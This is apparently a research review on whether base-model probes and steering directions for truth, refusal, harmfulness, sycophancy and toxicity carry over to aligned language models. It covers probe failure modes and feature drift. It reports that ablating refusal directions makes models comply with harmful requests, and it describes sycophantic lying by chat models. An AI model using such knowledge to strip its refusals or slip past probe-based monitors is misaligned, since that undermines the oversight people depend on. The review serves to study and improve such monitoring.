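A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a mean-difference direction. Without rescaling, the cosine between the base and distilled directions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which group of prompts Tsatsos held out. After Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosine settled at about 0.82. All the angles above use this scaling.

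Rescaling single coordinates doesn't solve the other problem, which is that activations hardly vary in most directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that its data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe's weights in the remaining directions barely affect its scores, but the ordinary cosine between two probes counts them in full. Noise in the fitting can therefore lower the cosine between two probes that agree on almost every prompt.

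For example, suppose activations have two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but their scores, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, have a correlation of 0.98 because x₁ varies much more than x₂.

Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

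where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula is the same as the one for the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In the example it gives 0.98.

They tested the Mahalanobis cosine on datasets of true and false statements, sycophantic answers and other kinds of lying. They trained a probe on each dataset, tested it on the others, and compared its AUC on each target dataset with its similarity to a probe trained on that dataset. A straight-line fit explained 98% of the variation in AUC with the Mahalanobis cosine and 56% with the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs where transfer was excellent. For instance, a probe trained on statements true by definition reached an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

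That result was for transfer between datasets within a single model. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found R² values of at least 0.93 in eight settings that covered three models, several layers and subjects other than truth, but each setting again involved only one model. It is therefore untested whether the measure predicts transfer from a base model to an aligned one as accurately.

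Their mathematics does apply to that case, and it shows what should replace cos θ when the classes are not round. Let δ be the difference between the class averages and let Σ_w be the covariance within the classes, averaged over the two. If the scores in each class are normal, then

AUC = Φ(s/√2), with s = w·δ / √(wᵀ Σ_w w)

If the classes are spherical and the weight vector is at an angle θ to δ, s equals d'·cos θ. When the Mahalanobis cosine is computed with Σ_w instead of Σ, its value between a frozen probe and the best linear probe equals the fraction of the separation that the frozen probe keeps.

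The same angle can go with very different losses. Suppose the class averages are 2 units apart along w, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, and post-training adds a gap of 1.15 units at right angles to w. This turns the line between the averages by 30°, but the frozen probe's AUC stays at 0.92 because nothing has changed along w. If the standard deviation in the new direction is 5, the frozen probe keeps 99% of the separation that a refitted probe would achieve. If it is 0.5, the frozen probe keeps only 65%, and a refitted probe reaches an AUC of 0.98.

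For the same reason, the cosine of 0.72 for the 7B OLMo model in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* is not enough on its own to predict how much accuracy a frozen probe would lose.

The Mahalanobis cosine has limited practical use for that question because computing it requires labelled examples from the new model, which are enough to measure the frozen probe's AUC directly. The cosine also predicts transfer less well when the reference is a mean-difference direction, with an R² of 0.79.

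### Why a frozen probe needs shared coordinates

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) generalizes the claim that only some directions matter to a probe. Lee and Kondor use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that no probe in a given set responds to. They prove that if linear probes on two models can produce the same family of scores across inputs, the two activation spaces match once those directions are discarded, though the discarded parts can differ in any way.

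"Match" here means that an invertible linear map takes one space to the other. A frozen probe doesn't apply this map, which may be complicated. Lee and Kondor also prove, under mild conditions, that two models with identical outputs can have different final-layer activations, as long as a linear map and a shift connect them. A frozen probe could therefore fail on a model that behaves exactly like the one it was trained on.

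Their experiments therefore fit the map first, by running the same unlabelled inputs through two models and learning to predict the source model's probe-visible coordinates from the target's activations. They then applied the source probes to the predicted coordinates. Probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.97 on Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, with jailbreak detection the worst. In a test on artificial data, transfer got steadily worse as a concept rotated out of the directions the probes covered. The results support the geometric argument, but they don't show that an unadapted probe would work.

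A frozen probe probably works on an aligned model because post-training starts from the base model's weights and so tends to keep its coordinates. Tsatsos cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which directions for detecting deliberately planted backdoors transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing the rotation of the representations corrected only about half of the drift, and correcting all of it also required stretching or skewing the space along about 16 to 64 dimensions.

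### What the geometry cannot settle

Even a frozen probe that ranks prompts perfectly leaves open whether later layers use its direction when the model writes an answer.

Ying and colleagues found a direction that classified true and false statements well across all their datasets. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along it while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. This reduced the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, whereas steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. All the effects were small, and the factual questions may have favoured the specific directions.

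A direction that does affect behaviour can still be a mixture of features, some of which affect it more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 11% to 14% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 10.5% of the answers on average, compared with 5.9% for an equal number that ranked high only on the probe list and 1.0% for random ones. Post-training could in principle change how the model uses such a direction without changing the probe's AUC much.

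*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two tests that address use directly. Amnesic probing removes the component of an activation along the probe's weight vector,

x̃ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

and measures how the model's output changes, which tests whether the model needs the information. Activation patching replaces that component with the one from another input and checks whether the output shifts to match, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Tsatsos ran no causal test, so the stable AUCs are compatible both with an aligned model that consults the old harm direction before refusing and with one that no longer uses it.

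## Which safety concepts does alignment training preserve, and which does it change?

Post-training leaves the direction for factual truth almost unchanged, and a truth probe trained on the base model works about as well on the aligned model as one trained on the aligned model itself. Post-training changes refusal much more, and in most of the models tested, the base model's refusal direction has little effect on the aligned model. Aligned models still represent sycophancy, the tendency to give up their own answer to agree with the user. But this representation has less in common with those of other kinds of falsehood than it had in the base model, so a truth probe is less likely to detect sycophancy.

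### Factual truth

Du and colleagues studied truth using short statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". For each of six datasets, they computed a mean-difference direction from the other five and used it both as a probe and for steering. In the steering experiment, they asked the model whether a statement was true and tried to reverse its answer by adding or subtracting the direction. An effect of 0 means the answer didn't change, and 1 means a complete reversal. The table gives the results for the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B.

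| Statements about | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
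| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe ranged from 2.3 points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than the aligned model's own probe. In Mistral 7B, it ranged from 0.2 points less accurate to 4.7 points more accurate. The steering effects differed by at most 0.04 in either family. The steering result is stronger evidence than a stable AUC because it shows that the aligned model's later layers still respond to the base model's direction when the model judges a statement.

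Du and colleagues also swapped activations between the base and aligned models. They recorded one model's activations on a true statement and inserted them into the other, one position and layer at a time, while it read a matching false statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the inserted activation carried relevant knowledge. Activations from the base model almost always had this effect in the aligned model, but activations from the aligned model often failed to have it in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to add new representations of facts while the old ones remain usable, which is encouraging for using base-model probes on aligned models.

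These statements are all short and uncontroversial, and the experimenters wrote them or took them from existing datasets. A probe that can separate the true ones from the false ones may still miss a model's own lies.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Du and colleagues looked for this direction in three models: the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's instruct version, and Tulu 3 SFT, which a different developer trained from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They computed a mean-difference direction from harmful and harmless requests in each model, then counted how many of 100 responses opened with a stock refusal phrase.

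| Requests and intervention | Base | SFT only | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

Removing the instruct model's own direction almost eliminated its refusals, while removing the base model's direction from it made little or no difference. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model also had little effect, although adding it to the base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%.

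The SFT-only model is a partial exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, a higher rate than in the base model. Removing the base direction had no effect, but this is weak evidence of a difference, because removing the SFT model's own direction reduced refusals only to 79%. Du and colleagues suggest that the preference training in the instruct model weakened an inner tendency to refuse. But the SFT and instruct models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training.

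The refusal direction from the SFT model worked much better in the instruct model than the one from the base model. Removing the SFT direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 98%. The largest change in refusal therefore seems to come early in post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports a similar sequence in released OLMo checkpoints. The base model showed little refusal, and a working direction appeared after SFT and was largely kept in later stages.

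Removing a direction is a harder test of similarity than probing with it. Suppose the aligned model's refusal signal lies along one line, and the experimenters remove the component along another line at an angle θ to it. The share of the signal that remains along the original line is

1 − cos²θ

If the base and aligned refusal directions are 45° apart, removing the base direction leaves half of the signal, which may be enough for the model to refuse as before. Under the assumptions of the earlier rotation formula, a frozen probe at the same angle would keep 71% of its separation. So if removing the base direction doesn't stop refusal, that doesn't prove that a base-trained refusal probe would fail as a classifier. But Du and colleagues found very low cosine similarity between the base direction and both aligned models' directions, which makes good transfer unlikely in Llama.

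Du and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other pairs, with mixed results. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while removing the instruct model's own direction lowered them to 0%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, compared with 4% for the chat model's own direction. They count Qwen as a failure of transfer too. Adding the base direction did induce far fewer refusals of harmless requests than adding the chat model's own (27% versus 68%), but removing it worked nearly as well as removing the chat model's own.

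### Base models that already refuse

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, although Du and colleagues' results might suggest that post-training creates refusal. In earlier experiments, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models.

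In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and removing the direction left it almost unable to refuse. This is evidence that chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism already present in the base model.

LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still induced refusals in the base model, but removing one did not reliably prevent them, so refusal in that model may not depend on a single direction. Removing Vicuna's refusal direction prevented refusals in Vicuna, but removing the base model's direction did not.

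Together, the two studies suggest that transfer in Gemma 2 9B is one-way. The aligned model's refusal direction controls the base model, but the base model's direction barely affects the aligned one. The angle between the two directions can't explain this difference, since it is the same for transfer either way.

One possible explanation is that subtracting averages gives a poor estimate of the refusal direction in a model that seldom refuses. In a base model, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect their subject matter or harmfulness. The base Llama figures are consistent with this, since removing the model's own direction only lowered refusals from 21% to 17%. Post-training may also add new refusal mechanisms alongside an old one. The aligned model could then refuse without the old mechanism, while the direction found in the aligned model would still overlap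 with that mechanism enough to affect the base model. The published experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Chat data in "base" models

An objection to all of these comparisons is that recent base models may not be pure predictors of internet text. "Qwen2 Technical Report" states that Qwen2's pre-training data included instruction data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. The refusal experiments used Qwen 1.5, whose pre-training data is less clear, but its base model handled the chat template without difficulty. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe material out of its pre-training data, which could also make refusals more likely by removing examples of compliance. Any model trained on web text from after ChatGPT's release may also have been trained on ChatGPT's refusals.

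If a base model has already been trained on chat transcripts, some of the apparent preservation through post-training is due to the two stages using similar data. Qwen 1.5, where removing the base direction worked best, may be an example.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its pre-training data predate ChatGPT, so a model can learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts. Pythia 12B, trained on the public Pile dataset, refused 13% in a follow-up check. It refused every request when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. Ordinary web text contains many examples of people saying they can't help, and a model that predicts text can reproduce them when the prompt makes such a reply likely. Because refusal rates depend on the prompt, no single rate characterises a base model.

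Base and chat mechanisms match closely in Qwen and Gemma but not in LLaMA 1. Chat data in pre-training could explain the match, but LLaMA 1 is also less capable, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The last part of pre-training can also affect refusal in ways that appear only later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of a model, each given different data in the final stretch of pre-training. Their refusal rates were close after SFT but diverged clearly after identical training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. A probe builder can therefore infer little about refusal from the label "base", and even if probes transfer well from one developer's base model, they may not transfer well from another's.

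### Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

Tsatsos's harm probes worked well on aligned models, which seems to conflict with the changes in refusal because the probes also contrasted harmful with harmless prompts. Much of this conflict disappears if recognizing that a request is harmful is separate from refusing it, as Zhao and colleagues found in aligned models.

Activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template, and a causal test gives further evidence that the model represents the two separately. The model was given a harmless instruction and asked whether that instruction could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. It normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the instruction had become harmful. Steering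 along the refusal direction, taken from the end of the template, generally left the answer at "No". If the two directions represented the same thing, both should have changed the answer in the same way.

The interventions differed slightly. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect otherwise. But the low similarity between the directions (an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2) also suggests that they are distinct.

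This separation may explain why Tsatsos found much less change than Du and colleagues. Tsatsos read the end of the request, where harmfulness should dominate, and found a moderate rotation. Du and colleagues chose the position that gave the most effective refusal direction, which was at or next to the end of the template in the aligned Llama models but a few tokens earlier, at about the end of the request, in the base model. Their base "refusal" direction for Llama may therefore have been mostly a harmfulness direction, and its low cosine similarity to the aligned models' refusal directions may partly reflect a comparison of two different concepts.

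Token position can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Gemma 2 9B both directions came from the final token and the base direction still did not control refusal in the aligned model.

The tokens of the request are probably the safer place to read for a probe that has to survive post-training. Zhao and colleagues also tested stability by fine-tuning aligned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, until the models started to comply with new ones. The models' harmfulness scores for those new requests barely changed. But the refusal representation was similarly stable, so narrow fine-tuning of this kind may change little inside the model. The experiment also doesn't test the step from base to aligned model, because it started from models that were already aligned.

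A stable harm direction still may not cover every kind of harm. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues steered against various harmfulness directions to try to make the model judge violent or hateful requests harmless. Steering against the direction for the same category worked on every request, while steering against the one for political campaigning worked on 32%. A harm probe trained on a few categories could therefore miss others in both the base and aligned models, and a transfer test using the same categories wouldn't reveal this.

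### The post-training method

"Aligned" covers several kinds of training, and they don't all change refusal in the same way. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions of each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B). The first version learned to imitate safe answers through SFT. The second also learned to write out its reasoning before deciding whether to answer. The third learned to favour good answers over bad ones through ORPO, a preference method that uses a fixed set of answer pairs.

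All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In every model family, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training. In Gemma, for instance, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 through the later layers.

The training methods also changed which layers showed the largest difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After SFT and ORPO in Llama and Qwen3, this difference, relative to the typical size of the activations, peaked in the later-middle layers and then declined. After reasoning-based training, it rose gradually without a sharp peak. The best layer for a probe may therefore depend on the alignment method, which someone choosing a layer on the base model can't know in advance.

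The three Gemma models also differed in how often they refused harmless XSTest prompts that sound harmful: the SFT model refused 36.0%, the ORPO model 31.6% and the reasoning-trained model 0.8%. A probe that predicts refusal would have to give very different results on these models to be right about all three, even though the prompts are harmless in every case.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method because they tried to match everything else, but the training data also differed. SFT used 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO needed pairs of answers and used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Some of the differences between ORPO and the other two methods could therefore come from the data. The study also left out online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it generates during training, so it doesn't cover a method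 used to make many current aligned models.

Comparing single refusal directions can also miss what two models share. Wollschläger and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, describe refusal as a cone that contains several independent directions. If so, the mean difference gives only the axis of the cone. Two models could have different axes and still share some of the directions that produce refusals, so a low cosine doesn't prove that post-training built refusal from nothing.

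Their steering results give some evidence on whether probes detect something the model uses. Steering the reasoning-trained Gemma model towards refusal cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points when applied at the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most. It cut the rate by only 5.8 points at the layers where swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts had the greatest effect on refusal. So in Gemma, the layers that looked best for separating prompts were also good places to influence behaviour. The same check is uninformative for Llama because steering damaged its general ability so badly that accuracy on ordinary exam questions fell to between 0% and 4%.

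### Sycophancy and factual truth

Du and colleagues tested whether the factual truth direction survives post-training. Ying and colleagues studied whether post-training changes how factual truth relates to other kinds of honesty, and found that it weakens the link to sycophantic lying.

A model first answered multiple-choice science questions. It then answered them again with a short biography of a user who claimed to be an expert and named an answer. If the model changed its original answer to the user's, the new answer counted as a sycophantic lie. Each lie was paired with an honest case that had the same question and biography, but in which the user named the model's original answer and the model kept it. The pairs prevent a probe from succeeding just by detecting an expert user or agreement with one.

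Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic and facts within fiction. They tested each probe on the sycophantic lies, always using the model they had trained it on.

| Model | Base, AUC on sycophantic lies | Chat, AUC on sycophantic lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The drop in AUC understates the loss. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the base models' AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a separation of 0.91 standard deviations, while the chat models' AUCs of 0.62 and 0.59 correspond to 0.43 and 0.32. Between a half and two-thirds of the separation is therefore gone in the chat models. Under the same assumption, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would catch about 8% of sycophantic lies in the base models and 2% to 3% in the chat models. The probes are too weak to use as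 an alarm even in the base models, and are close to useless in the chat models.

The chat models still represent sycophancy. A probe trained on sycophantic examples from the chat version of Llama 70B had an AUC above 0.95 on other examples of the same kind. But the two probe directions overlap less in the chat models than in the base models, a difference Ying and colleagues also found when they measured the overlap with the Mahalanobis cosine. They suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not alter the overlap to test whether behaviour changes, so the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together.

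The result is also less robust in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, where the gap between base and chat models appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. The gap may therefore depend partly on which of several possible truth directions the fitting procedure finds, and the Llama figures may not be typical of aligned models.

Steering gives another sign that sycophancy and factual truth have become separate in the chat model. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiment, most directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer, but the direction specific to sycophancy lowered them. It lowered them by more than the direction common to all kinds of truth, which did so by about 7%. These effects are much smaller than the near-reversals Du and colleagues found. The two studies used different steering strengths and layers, but they also differed in what they measured.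 Du and colleagues asked the model to label a statement true or false, while Ying and colleagues measured which answer it favoured to a factual question. A direction may control how a model labels a statement without much influence on what it says when it isn't asked to judge truth.

A truth probe validated only on a base model may miss sycophantic lies after alignment training. On base Llama 8B, the probe would probably do very well on factual statements and reach about 0.74 on sycophantic lies. Du and colleagues' results suggest that it would still do well on factual statements in the aligned model. Its score on sycophantic lies would probably fall, because the aligned model's own factual probe reaches only 0.59 on them and the two models' factual directions are nearly the same. This is an inference, since Ying and colleagues never transferred a probe between the models. A frozen base probe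 might keep some of its overlap with sycophancy, which would be easy to test.

The probe that scored 0.59 was already trained on the aligned model with the factual statements, so refitting it that way wouldn't solve the problem. Adding examples of sycophancy and other lies to the training data worked. A single probe trained on every kind of statement and lie in the study performed about as well on each as the best specialised probe. The sycophancy examples have to come from the aligned model's own answers, because whether an answer is a sycophantic lie depends on what that model would have said without the user's hint.

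## What does a base-model probe miss in an aligned model?

A base-model probe can miss three kinds of change that post-training makes. Post-training can make an existing feature active on inputs where it was never active in the base model. It can leave a concept in the activations, where the probe still detects it, but stop it from affecting the output. It can also add features that are largely absent from the base model, many of which are active on chat-template tokens. A base-model probe can still work as a filter for harmful requests despite these changes, but someone who uses one to explain an aligned model's behaviour may study the wrong features.

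### Old features in new roles

Sparse autoencoders can help show whether post-training creates new features or uses old ones differently. The version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used turns an activation x into a list of numbers z and rebuilds it as x̂:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that x̂ is close to x. These autoencoders had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

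If an autoencoder trained only on a base model can also reconstruct the chat model's activations, the base model's features are probably enough to describe most of what the chat model represents. Galichin and colleagues note that Kissane and colleagues found good transfer of this kind. On Mistral 7B, a base-model autoencoder does almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model. But the base autoencoder fails on the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's.

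Galichin and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths each and measured how much of the activations' variance the base autoencoders failed to explain. Switching from web text to chat transcripts raised the unexplained share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the loss came from the change of text. The base autoencoders were about 9% worse than ones trained on the chat models. Qwen2.5 lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation data in its pre-training.

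An autoencoder can get a good reconstruction score and still miss what matters for safety, because directions with large variance dominate the score. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that the refusal direction in the aligned OLMo 3 7B is among the directions along which activations vary least. An autoencoder could lose such a direction almost completely with little effect on its score.

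To look for changes in feature use, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version. They kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens depending on depth. The autoencoder's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so it captured much of what was different about the chat model. But only 10% to 50% of the features active in at least one model were active in both. With 100 active features in each model, that is about 18 to 67 shared features. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift". Some of it follows from how they chose the tokens, since very different activations would normally have different active features.

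The best evidence comes from an intervention on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues computed the chat model's refusal direction as a difference of averages. Then they looked for autoencoder features more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They took the top 64 features from each search and found the weighted sum of their directions that came closest to the refusal direction. They then removed this sum from the chat model's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones.

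| Features chosen from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Both lists of 64 features came from the same base-model autoencoder, but they had only five features in common. Someone who searched for harm-related features in the base model would therefore have missed most of those that control refusal in the chat model, even though the autoencoder contained them.

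The experiment is less conclusive about whether refusal is made entirely of old features. An autoencoder has far more feature directions than the activation has dimensions, so sums of them can approximate many directions, including new ones. The two searches also took activations from different tokens, which could explain some of the difference between the lists. The chat-model search used the last token of the template, and the base-model search used a line break after the instruction because the base model has no template.

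If drift makes a feature with direction d active with strength f on harmful prompts, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by f(w·d). Training the probe on the base model does little to point w along d when the feature was inactive on those prompts, so the probe may not respond to the feature in the aligned model. The frozen probe can still use the signals it learned, which may help explain why refitted harm probes usually rank prompts only a little better. A probe for the feature's original meaning would have a large w·d and could raise false alarms on harmful prompts.

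### Concepts that remain but lose their effect

Post-training can also change behaviour while leaving the relevant parts of the network almost unchanged. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, which they trained with DPO to produce less toxic text.

Their analysis starts from the MLP in each layer, whose output is a sum over neurons:

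MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Neuron i compares the incoming activation x with its key vector kᵢ. The function σ turns the result into a strength mᵢ, and the neuron adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the residual stream. Some value vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

To find value vectors linked to toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on 561,808 labelled internet comments, using the final layer's activations averaged over all tokens. The probe was 94% accurate, and they picked the 128 value vectors most similar to its weights. Subtracting the probe's direction from the final layer while the model generated text lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, which suggests that the direction affects the output.

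DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, yet every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The model activated the toxic vectors less strongly because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which reduced kᵢ·x for the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it.

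This explanation turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set selected neurons to the average strengths those neurons had after DPO. If weaker toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, changing those neurons alone should have reproduced most of it. The table gives average toxicity scores.

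| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and only 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The four groups contain all the neurons whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell after DPO, about half of all neurons, including some that push against toxicity and became more active. Changing the neurons in these groups came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it, but the comparison favours the groups because it leaves out the other half, whose contributions rose.

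The later result suggests that a frozen probe would work better after DPO than the word "bypass" implies. Yang and colleagues trained their toxicity probes on the original models, and the MLPs' total contribution along the probe's direction fell after DPO. A base-model probe at the final layer would therefore probably detect that the text had become less toxic. The net change was negligible in the first ten or so layers, so a probe at an early layer might still detect toxicity that later layers cancel, although the experimenters measured these changes only along the final layer's direction. Neither study ran the direct test, which would be to apply a frozen probe to the model after DPO and compare its scores with the toxicity of the output.

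A concept can also remain fully active and still have little influence on a particular decision. Reblitz-Richardson tested for this in the aligned OLMo 3 7B by measuring how much of what the model represents about right and wrong affects refusal. The experiment used computed directions that separate moral from neutral texts, and 42 pairs of matched requests on which the model's moral judgments were opposite. Swapping activations within a pair changed their projections onto the refusal direction and onto a direction for moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped only the moral part of the activation and measured how much of the full change remained.

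The restricted swap reproduced 46% of the change in the judgment reading with three moral directions and 66% with 16. With 16 directions it reproduced only 24% of the change in the refusal reading, roughly the same as with three. A single harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the change in the refusal reading. Refusal in this model thus seems to depend on a fairly narrow sense of harm and little on the rest of the moral representation. A probe for immoral content could therefore be very accurate in this model and still predict refusals poorly.

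The evidence for this is limited. The paper's closest confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. The model refused only about 17% of the most severe requests that were harmful because of the user's stated intent, so the main measure was a projection rather than actual refusals. The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where restricting the swap at layer 12 to moral directions kept 85% of the change in refusal and 79% of the change in judgment. Refusal in that model therefore appears to use moral content broadly. Researchers may have to check in each model whether a concept in the activations matters for a decision.

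### Features specific to the chat model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which makes it possible to look for features that only one of them has. It computes a single list of feature strengths fⱼ from both models' activations on the same text, and rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

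If the base model has no use for feature j, its direction dⱼ(base) should shrink to nothing. The usual measure compares the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖))

A Δ of 0.5 means the directions are equally long, and a Δ of 1 means the base direction has length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) called a feature chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, and showed that the original training method misclassifies many shared features as chat-only.

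The original method encourages sparsity by adding a penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖) for each feature. This causes two errors. First, if the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of representing it, and training shrinks its base direction to zero. Second, the penalty doesn't discourage duplicates. If both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1, the penalty is f(1 + 1) = 2f for one shared feature and f + f = 2f for two separate features, one for each model. Training can therefore learn the separate pair, which makes the concept look new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

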